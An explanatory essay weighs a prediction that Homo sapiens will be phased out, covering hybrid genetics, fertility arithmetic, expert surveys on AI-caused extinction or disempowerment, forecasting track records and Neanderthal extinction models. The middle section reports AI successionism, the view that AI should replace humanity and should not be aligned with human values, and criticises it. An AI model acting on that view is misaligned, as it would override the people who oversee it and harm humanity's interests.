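Reproductive isolation usually develops as a side effect of long separation. Each population collects genetic changes that work well with its own DNA but have never occurred alongside the other population's changes. If each population has 10 such changes, there are 100 new pairings that could harm a hybrid. With 1,000 each, there are a million. Most pairings are harmless, so a serious barrier generally requires a very large number of changes.

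Reproductive isolation takes a long time in large mammals. Polar bears and brown bears separated hundreds of thousands of years ago and still have fertile offspring together, and over 400,000 years of gradual separation did not fully isolate Neanderthals from our ancestors. A 600-year phase-out of Homo sapiens would span about 20 human generations.

Genetic engineers could in principle produce a separate lineage much faster. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined a wealthy, engineered "GenRich" class that eventually could not have children with unmodified "Naturals". Rearranging chromosomes might achieve this within a few generations, although a small difference would not be enough. Przewalski's horse has 66 chromosomes and the domestic horse 64, yet their hybrids are fertile. Parents would also need a reason to pay for a change that prevented their children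 from having children with almost everyone else.

If nobody builds such a barrier, the outcome depends largely on who has children with whom. Suppose two groups are the same size, one with edited genes and one without. If a certain share of people in each generation have children with someone from the other group, and half of those children join each group, the average genetic difference between the groups shrinks by that share every generation.

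| Share who have children with the other group | Difference left after 300 years | Time for the difference to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | About 90 years |
| 5% | 60% | About 400 years |
| 1% | 90% | About 2,100 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 21,000 years |

Unequal access could keep the groups apart. If only rich people can afford editing, and rich people mostly marry each other, the difference will fade slowly. New edits could also replace the differences that mixing removes. If editing adds one unit of difference every generation and 5 per cent of people have children with someone from the other group, the gap grows to about 20 units and stays there. Society could become very unequal, and most people could recognise the edited at once. The two groups would still be one species, since they could have healthy children together.

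Where people mix freely, edits spread through the population instead. If parents have a useful variant added to 1 per cent of embryos in every generation, people choose partners without regard to it, and carriers have no more children than others, about 17 per cent of newborns carry it after ten generations, most of them by inheritance. If this happened with thousands of variants over a very long time, Homo sapiens might undergo pseudoextinction, meaning that it would evolve into a new species, with most people's family lines continuing into that species.

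An augmented group that cut itself off would have to sustain its own numbers. Suppose 10 million people genetically edited their children and had children only with each other, but averaged 1.4 per woman, as many prosperous populations now do. Each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last, and after 300 years there would be about 170,000 of them. To replace everyone else, they would have to have larger families, keep recruiting outsiders or find a way to produce people without relying on parents who want children.

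## Expert opinion and the record of long-range forecasts

Van der Erve's prediction appeared in a collection of experts' essays, but it is unclear whether other experts share it, because hardly any surveys have covered a gradual phase-out. Even if experts did agree, their agreement would be only as reliable as their record of forecasting so far ahead.

### The canvass that produced the prediction

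In early 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 2,000 people to answer questions for *Being Human in 2035*. It received 301 responses, 191 of which included a written reply to the essay question. The centre calls the survey nonscientific because it chose the invitees itself, largely from lists it had built up in earlier studies. It also encouraged them to share the link, so some responses may have come from people it never invited, and the survey has no true response rate. The responses amount to at most 15 per cent of the invitations.

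The centre asked how AI was likely to change the essence of being human over the next decade. Half the respondents expected changes for better and worse about equally, 23 per cent expected changes mostly for the worse and 16 per cent mostly for the better. About 60 per cent thought the change would be deep or even revolutionary. The centre did not ask about births, extinction or a successor. The prediction of a phase-out is therefore one contributor's answer to an open question, and nobody knows how many of the other 300 would agree.

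The centre repeated the exercise a year later, sending more than 4,000 invitations and receiving 386 responses. According to its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 82 per cent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. More than half expected AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions. That phrase could cover both suggesting a film and sentencing a criminal, so these respondents were not necessarily predicting gradual disempowerment.

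A few contributors went further in their essays. Severin Field, a doctoral student at the University of Louisville, warned that humans could fall so far behind AI systems or augmented minds that they "lose via natural selection". Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI governance institute in London, expects people to stop existing. The centre did not ask the other contributors about either possibility.

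### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project. Its lead researcher ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2024 results appeared in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading outlets for AI research. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

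The researchers estimated the probability that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent. A quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field agrees on nothing.

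The question combines two of the four outcomes that "phase-out" can refer to. Someone who was sure that people would survive in comfort but lose all influence could answer 90 per cent, and so could someone who expected everyone to be dead by 2040. The question also doesn't specify speed, and it counts only outcomes that AI causes. A researcher might reasonably leave out a scenario in which people died out because they had too few children while machines merely kept things running.

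Small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be 56 years later than the first.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about how likely extinction or disempowerment was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI progress in general, although loss of control is only one way AI progress could cause either outcome. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability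 above 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question.

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer. In 2024, 51 per cent of those who did gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If everyone else would have given a lower probability, the true share would be about 4 per cent. That is unlikely, because busy researchers ignore surveys for many reasons, but the low response rate could still make the result quite inaccurate. The survey also probably under-represents the companies that build the most capable systems, because they now publish less in the outlets where AI Impacts found its names.

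More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But they could want this while thinking extinction very unlikely, because even a 1 per cent chance of it is a serious risk. Their policy preferences are therefore no substitute for estimates of its likelihood.

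### People who study catastrophes

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Attendees were likely to give high figures, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom work on reducing it. One critic also complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views.

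The respondents disagreed about what they were estimating, so their comments are more informative than their numbers. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another distinguished losing control from deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many human values. A third thought extinction less than 10 per cent likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Respondents could therefore disagree about whether a phase-out that people had chosen was a catastrophe or a success.

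The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction separately. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) describes how 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) and 89 experts debated their estimates over four months. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' was 3 per cent, and the debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

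Neither figure applies to a phase-out through low birth rates, because the 2100 deadline is too early. The tournament defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, and even if all births had stopped in 2024, hundreds of millions of people would still be alive in 2100. A forecaster who was certain that humanity would gradually die out by 2600 should still have put the chance of extinction by 2100 at zero.

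Some surveys define catastrophe in a way that excludes a gradual decline. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 of these had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. If couples decided to have one child instead of two, the population would shrink without those decisions causing any deaths.

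### What the public thinks

Americans are more pessimistic than AI researchers, at least when pollsters ask bluntly. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that 85 per cent of the chatbot users in the same poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The word "destroy" suggests an attack or an accident more than a long decline, and "somewhat likely" can cover a very wide range of probabilities.

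The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as a success (Teslo, 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). Sixty-five per cent rejected a world without work, 59 per cent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo concludes that most people dislike even the optimistic version of the future. But people often accept a change they dislike in the abstract once it arrives in small, convenient pieces, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to happen.

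The closest thing to a poll on merging with machines is a November 2021 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked roughly 10,000 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. About 20 per cent would want such an implant themselves, which would still be a very large number of customers.

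The Elon University centre that ran the two expert canvasses also polls the public. In its *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of American adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and even if all of them were opposed, people elsewhere could still augment themselves or have fewer children.

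### Those who welcome a successor

Some people who expect AI to replace humanity also want it to. AI successionism is the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans then disappear. One of its most active advocates is Dan Faggella, the founder of the market research firm Emerj. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York about what he calls a "worthy successor". By this he means an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

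1. Humans are one stage in the evolution of life, and no species keeps its form for ever.
2. Being human is not what gives a life moral value. Capacities such as conscious experience do, and machines could have them to a far greater degree.
3. Something will eventually surpass humanity.
4. The most important task is therefore to make sure that whatever does so deserves to.

In a January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright on Nonzero, Faggella discussed two traits that a worthy successor would need. In his essays he calls them consciousness and autopoiesis, a being's ability to keep creating itself and developing new powers. An AI that filled the galaxy with machinery but felt nothing would not qualify. Faggella therefore objects to a careless race to build AI and has called for international coordination to prevent one.

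One problem with the argument is that there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and people who handed over the world to an AI that only appeared to be conscious could not take it back. Another is that even if a machine's life were worth more than a person's, it would not follow that the machine could take the person's place, just as a happy family has no right to an unhappy family's house.

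Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, reported on the successionist movement in 2026. At Faggella's symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel found that successionists think it is wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values, which most AI companies try to do. On a Vox podcast, she discussed how much successionism borrows from older religious hopes of salvation and transcendence. That may help explain why it appeals to people who are not religious, but it does not show that successionism is false.

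Humanists reply that successionists measure people by the wrong standard. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Defining intelligence as completing tasks ranks a machine that completes more of them above us, but it leaves out that people also love, suffer and take responsibility for each other. A successionist could answer that future machines may do these things too. The dispute would then depend partly on facts about machine minds, and partly on whether it is permissible for people to prefer their own kind, as Finneron-Burns thinks it is.

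### Displaced or transformed

Émile Torres thinks the word "successionism" makes the movement look smaller than it is. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want independent AI systems to displace humanity from people who want humans to become posthumans, for example by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The second group often objects strongly to the first, but Torres calls both pro-extinctionist because *Homo sapiens* would be gone in either case.

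Torres's main example of the second group is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2017, Altman wrote that people could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a later post in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Elon Musk used the same metaphor in October 2026, when he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great outcome for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, though Musk did not say in the post what would happen to the people.

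In biologists' terms, displacement by AI systems would be a true extinction, while a gradual transformation of everyone's descendants would be a pseudoextinction. Uploading is harder to classify, because a copied mind might remember a human childhood but would not be biologically descended from anyone.

Torres acknowledges that some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, but considers this implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who were "in the way" and consumed valuable resources. This assumes that powerful beings keep only what is useful to them, yet humans already spend money on protecting pandas. Humans have also wiped out many species they had nothing against, so Torres is right that coexistence would need some protection, but wrong to treat its failure as obvious. It also seems unfair to call people pro-extinctionist for wanting better medicine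 or longer lives if they would oppose the disappearance of everyone else.

Whether a successor *will* replace humanity is a separate question from whether it *should*, and writers combine the answers in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues think people may lose their influence and want to prevent it. Sutton considers succession inevitable and thinks people should accept it. Faggella would welcome the right successor but fears that people will build the wrong one. Vallor rejects the ideal of a successor altogether.

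People can move from one question to the other without noticing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideas presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about the dangers of AI. This is a reason for suspicion when someone who likes the idea of replacement also calls it inevitable, but the same could be said of people who think extinction is unlikely because they find it too horrible.

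People who approve of succession can make it more likely if they have enough power. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises an essay in which David A. Price calls some figures in the industry "cheerful apocalyptics". If such people ran the leading AI companies, their wishes would be much stronger evidence about the future than a philosopher's approval.

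### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are among the few people who predicted that machines would succeed humans and gave dates that anyone can now check.

| Prediction | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: a $10 million supercomputer matches the human brain's computing power before 2010 | 1988 | Virginia Tech built one of the required speed for about $5 million in 2003 |
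| Moravec: a $1,000 personal computer does so by 2030 | 1988 | A $700 graphics card reached the required speed in 2017 |
| Moravec: general-purpose robots do household chores by about 2010 | 1999 | Household robots in 2010 were mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Kurzweil: a computer beats the best human chess player by 2000 | 1990 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Kurzweil: life expectancy passes 100 by 2019 | 1999 | It was about 73 worldwide and 84 in Japan |
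| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 1999 | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast computing well but robotics and medicine badly. Computers matched the brain's speed earlier than Moravec predicted, but only by his own estimate of that speed, about 10 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil's estimate was 2,000 times higher. The prediction that Homo sapiens will be phased out involves births, implants and lifespans, so their failed forecasts about robots and medicine are probably more relevant to it than their successful ones about computing.

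Forecasters also rate their own predictions generously. In 2010, Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they rated more than half simply false.

The predictions most relevant to succession are for dates that have not yet arrived. Moravec expected robots to reach human-level intelligence by about 2040. Kurzweil predicted that by 2099, people who exist as software would vastly outnumber people who still think with biological neurons. This could happen even if the number of biological people did not fall.

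Earlier AI researchers were sometimes far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of such forecasts to see whether they justify discounting new ones. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated how much there was. Simon's failed forecast is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but machines may still do what he expected, several decades later than he predicted.

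### How population forecasts have fared

Demographers have better data than people who forecast AI, and they have been forecasting for longer. In the late 1950s, the United Nations projected a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. The projection was close partly by luck, because errors for different regions cancelled out. Population momentum also helped, since many of the people alive in 2000, or their parents, had already been born.

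The UN's projections for the end of this century have been less stable:

| UN revision | Projected world population in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 11.2 billion |
| 2017 | 11.2 billion |
| 2019 | 10.9 billion |
| 2022 | 10.4 billion |
| 2024 | 10.2 billion |

Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) notes that the UN's 2022 revision was the first to project a population peak before 2100. By 2024 the UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

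The UN's projection of world population in 2100 fell by a billion in nine years. Nobody can yet say the earlier projection was wrong, and the latest figure is still within the range of 9.5 to 13.3 billion that the UN gave in 2015 with 95 per cent confidence. The lack of any upward revision is more worrying. If each revision had made full use of the evidence at the time, the next one would have been as likely to go up as down. The run of downward revisions suggests that the UN's method reacts too slowly to falling birth rates, as Fernández-Villaverde argues.

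Forecasts of South Korean fertility have already proved too high and then too low. Around 2018, the UN expected about 350,000 births there in 2023, but there were 230,000. In 2019, South Korea's statistical office expected the total fertility rate to bottom out at 0.86 in 2021 and then recover, but it fell to 0.72 in 2023. The office then overcorrected, forecasting 0.65 for 2025, when the rate actually rose to about 0.8.

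People have also predicted depopulation before. In 1935 the statistician Enid Charles calculated that if fertility and mortality in England and Wales kept falling as they had recently, the population would drop from about 40 million to 4.4 million by 2035. It is now about 62 million because of a baby boom that hardly anyone foresaw, longer lives and immigration. Charles's calculation was correct, and she offered other projections with different assumptions. It would have been a mistake to treat the steepest one as a forecast, and the same problem applies to Swanson and Tayman's extinction date of 2394.

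### Forecasters who keep score

In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few tests of formal long-range forecasts. They examined probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for slow-moving changes, such as the spread of nuclear weapons and shifts in national borders, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods.

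Twenty-five years is only about one human generation, and most research on forecasting covers much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. The article also reports that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on one evolving set of questions. But neither people nor AI systems can learn from their mistakes in forecasting the year 2300, because they will have no results to check their forecasts against.

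Recent forecasts about AI itself have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September.

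The worst miss was in pure mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The same researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent. Their mistake does not show whether that estimate is too high or too low, because faster progress could bring both greater dangers and better ways to prevent them.

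Some forecasts were about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Other forecasts were also fairly close, except one for a cybersecurity test that was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers estimated dates for 32 achievements, and judged the estimates "just right" overall. But that verdict came soon after the release of ChatGPT, and the date by which the researchers see a 50 per cent chance that machines will outdo people at every task has since moved from 2061 to 2042.

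Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who had correctly predicted AI's mathematical ability might still have been wrong about how soon AI would change ordinary life. A phase-out depends on changes in ordinary life, so success at forecasting test scores is weak evidence that someone can predict a phase-out.

Nearly all forecasters are overconfident. Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90 per cent certain would prove correct. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could make more than half of them right. A range of 0 to 100 was certain to contain the answer, but few people like to admit that they know so little.

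Forecasting contests have not shown whose predictions about extinction are more reliable. The organisers of the 2022 tournament later checked its short-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. People who gave high probabilities of extinction had been about as accurate on these questions as people who gave low ones.

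### Ten, fifty and three hundred years

Expert judgement is a fairly good guide to the size of the world population over the next ten years, because most of the people who will be alive in 2036 are alive now. It is a poorer guide to births in a single country, as South Korea's experience shows. It makes sense to expect AI to progress somewhat faster than most experts predict, and to affect society more slowly than that progress alone would suggest. Falling births and growing reliance on AI in 2036 would fit van der Erve's prediction of a phase-out but would not confirm it, because they would fit most of the alternatives equally well.

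The range of possible outcomes is much wider fifty years from now, though extinction through low fertility is still arithmetically impossible by then. The UN expects about 10 billion people in 2076, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect that the population will have been shrinking for 20 years from a peak of about 9 billion. Both forecasts assume that people will live much as they do now, but the median AI researcher expects machines to surpass people at every task by 2042. The surveys give good reason to take a loss of human control within this period seriously. They cannot establish whether its probability is 2 per cent or 20, because question wording and the selection of respondents alone could account for a difference that large.

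There is almost no record of how forecasts hold up over 300 years, apart from one famous example. In 1696 the English statistician Gregory King estimated that England had 5.5 million people, which is close to modern estimates, and expected it to have 11 million in about 2300. England and Wales passed 11 million before 1821, nearly five centuries early, and now have almost eight times as many people as King's rate of growth implies. He had excellent data for his time, but he could not have known about the industrial revolution or modern medicine.

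A forecast like King's would be unreliable today even with better data. If fertility stays at 1.6 children per woman instead of 1.5, the population after ten generations will be nearly twice as large. South Korea's statistical office was off by more than 0.1 children per woman when it forecast fertility only two years ahead.

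## What a careful assessment would require

Later readers could tell that Gregory King's forecast for England was wrong because he gave a number and a date. Van der Erve gave neither, and nobody can assess a prediction until it is clear what would count against it.

### What would happen, and by when

To be checkable, the prediction has to name an outcome, a way to measure it and a deadline. Each outcome that people call a phase-out needs its own prediction.

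| Outcome | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Population dwindles to nothing | By 2600, fewer than 5,000 biological humans are alive |
| Humans survive, AI holds their roles | By 2100, AI systems that no person or government can switch off receive more than half of the world's income |
| Humans change into something else | By 2600, most people could not have healthy, fertile children with someone born in 2026 |
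| People hand over deliberately | By 2200, countries with most of the world's people have given AI systems permanent authority by law |
| Van der Erve's full prediction | By 2600, fewer than 5,000 biological humans are alive, mainly because of low births, and a successor population is growing |

The 2022 forecasting tournament used the same threshold of 5,000 people. The last statement adds two conditions, one about births and one about a successor. Without the condition about births, a famine caused by AI companies buying up farmland would confirm van der Erve's prediction. The condition about a successor rules out Dougan's forecast, in which the machines stop when the last person dies.

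The prediction needs a deadline, because without one it could never be proved wrong. Its supporters could always say the replacement will happen later. The deadline also determines how low fertility would have to be. For the world's population to fall from 8 billion to 5,000 by 2600, women would have to average about one child each from now on, which is roughly Colombia's present level. If the deadline were 3000, the average could be about 1.35.

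### How long species last

The next step is to find out how often similar things have happened. This frequency, called a base rate, gives a starting estimate that evidence about the particular case can raise or lower.

*Parting ways* (2026), a study of when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, gives an average duration of 1.6 to 2.3 million years for mammal species of the past 66 million years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a shorter median for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. If *Homo sapiens* faced the same risk as a typical hominin, its chance of ending in any given 600-year period would be less than 0.1 per cent.

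These durations are rough because the first and last members of a species are seldom found as fossils. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) list published dates that give Neanderthals only about 90,000 years. When they allowed for missing fossils, the estimate rose to about 830,000 years. Some of these species may also have ended by evolving into a later species, which is called pseudoextinction, so the figures do not measure only the risk of dying out.

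Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors avoided most of these problems by using our own species' record. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

P = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million, which practically rules out a risk that high. The whole genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and it would have had a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long with a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000.

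Only a species that has already survived for a long time can date its own fossils, so its record might look reassuring even if it had merely been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this and found that correcting for luck less than doubles the upper limits. If science can arise by chance at any time, a species at high risk will usually die out before developing it. The few exceptions will mostly have developed it early and so will have a short history, which means a long history is still evidence of low risk. The record would be useless only if science always took close to 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers find implausible.

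A much more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only dangers that have not grown, such as asteroids and volcanoes. People 50,000 years ago did not face nuclear weapons, reliable contraception or AI. President Kennedy put the chance that the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even. If he was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000.

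The base rate therefore cannot refute the prediction of a phase-out. But a 10 per cent chance of extinction over 600 years is about 1 in 5,700 a year, some 15 times the limit of 1 in 87,000. Anyone who gives a probability that high has to attribute nearly all of it to conditions that earlier humans never faced, and the evidence for a phase-out must concern those conditions. A constant yearly risk also poorly describes extinction through low births, which could happen only after many generations.

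### Henry Gee's case for an early end

The palaeontologist Henry Gee thinks the fossil record should worry us more than this. In Scientific American's *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Mammal species usually last about a million years, and ours was so rare for most of its 315,000 years that it nearly died out, perhaps more than once.
2. As a result, all of humanity has less genetic variation than a few troupes of wild chimpanzees, and a species with little variation is less likely to survive.
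3. Sperm quality has fallen, possibly because of pollution or the stress of city life, and people are having fewer children because of economic pressure and women's greater freedom.
4. Humans take between 25 and 40 per cent of all the organic matter that plants produce, and are damaging the habitat they depend on.
5. A species can therefore owe an "extinction debt", which means that habitat loss has already made its extinction inevitable although its numbers still look healthy.

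Gee suspects that the population will soon collapse, but he gives no date. Even extinction within 10,000 years would be very early by the standard he starts from, the average lifespan of a mammal species. If that average is a million years and the risk is constant, a species has about a 1 per cent chance of going extinct in any given 10,000 years. His other four points have to justify any higher estimate.

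Low genetic variation is a weak reason to expect extinction while the population is large. Humans have little variation because the human population was once small. Each child has about 60 mutations that neither parent had, so some 130 million births a year produce nearly 8 billion new mutations, more than two for every position in the human genome. Our ancestors also survived with little variation when there were far fewer of them.

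Gee also writes that the birth rate is now well below the death rate in most countries, but about twice as many people are born worldwide each year as die. He may have meant that fertility is below replacement, which is true in most countries, but population momentum can keep births above deaths for decades after fertility falls that low.

Extinction debt is a real phenomenon in ecology. After a forest has shrunk to a few patches, some species may survive there for generations even though the patches are too small to sustain them. To show that humans carry such a debt, one would have to show that the planet can no longer feed even a small population. Gee shows only that people now use much of the planet. Falling births would ease this problem, since a billion people need much less farmland than eight billion. His argument is therefore better evidence for a decline than for extinction.

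### The Neanderthal precedent

Neanderthals are the nearest precedent for the end of our species. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe. Researchers have attributed their disappearance to small numbers, climate, new diseases, competition with the newcomers, and absorption through interbreeding. More than one of these may be right.

In *Living on the edge* (2019), Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues tested how small a drop in fertility could have driven Neanderthals extinct. They simulated 70,000 Neanderthals in three connected regions, using birth and death rates based on hunter-gatherers and great apes. They then lowered the fertility of the youngest mothers, aged 18 to 20, and counted the population as extinct once fewer than 5,000 remained.

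| Fertility of the youngest mothers | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% |
| 2.7% lower | 53% |
| About 5% lower | 75% |
| 8% lower | 93% |

The conclusion that a small fall in fertility could have ended the Neanderthals makes extinction look easier than it was in the simulation. The simulated population had a 26 per cent chance of extinction even without the fall, and the lower fertility had to last for thousands of years. A decline from 70,000 people to 5,000 over 10,000 years takes about 400 generations, each only 0.7 per cent smaller than the last.

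The same arithmetic applies to billions of people. If each generation were 3.5 per cent smaller than the one before, which corresponds to about 2.03 children per woman, 8 billion people would also shrink to 5,000 in 10,000 years. A large population therefore gives no protection against a decline that never stops, though it does protect against several dangers that can wipe out a small one.

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated three of these dangers: harmful mating between relatives, random runs of deaths or of births of one sex, and Allee effects, in which reproduction suffers because there are too few people. In a small band, for example, a woman may find no suitable partner, or no one to help with her children. Vaesen and colleagues calculated the share of women who give birth in a year as

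E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where p₀ is the share in a large population, N is the number of people and A is the strength of the Allee effect. They set p₀ at 33 per cent, or one birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, the share falls to 25 per cent, or one birth every four years. This was enough to end the population in all ten simulations, although many living hunter-gatherers have equally long gaps between births. With the same A, the share would be 8 per cent among 100 people, but practically unchanged among 8 billion.

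Inbreeding alone threatened only groups of about 50. The newest genetic evidence also makes it an unlikely main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly their last 12,000 years. Harmful mutations had not built up over time, and these Neanderthals lacked the signs of mating between close relatives that earlier researchers had found in Siberia. They apparently lived in larger or better connected groups.

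The evidence of interbreeding is one-sided. Researchers have read the genomes of 13 *Homo sapiens* who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. But none of the 16 late Neanderthals with comparable data had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among *Homo sapiens*, or may have been less likely to survive or reproduce in Neanderthal groups.

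The DNA evidence so far counts against the idea that Neanderthals were simply absorbed into a larger population. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate that small but repeated arrivals of *Homo sapiens* could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither group had an advantage. If newcomers supply 1 per cent of the parents in each generation, less than 2 per cent of the original ancestry is left after 400 generations. If this happened, the last Neanderthals in at least some places should have carried a good deal of *Homo sapiens* DNA, but researchers have not yet found one who did. Absorption may still have happened in regions they have not sampled.

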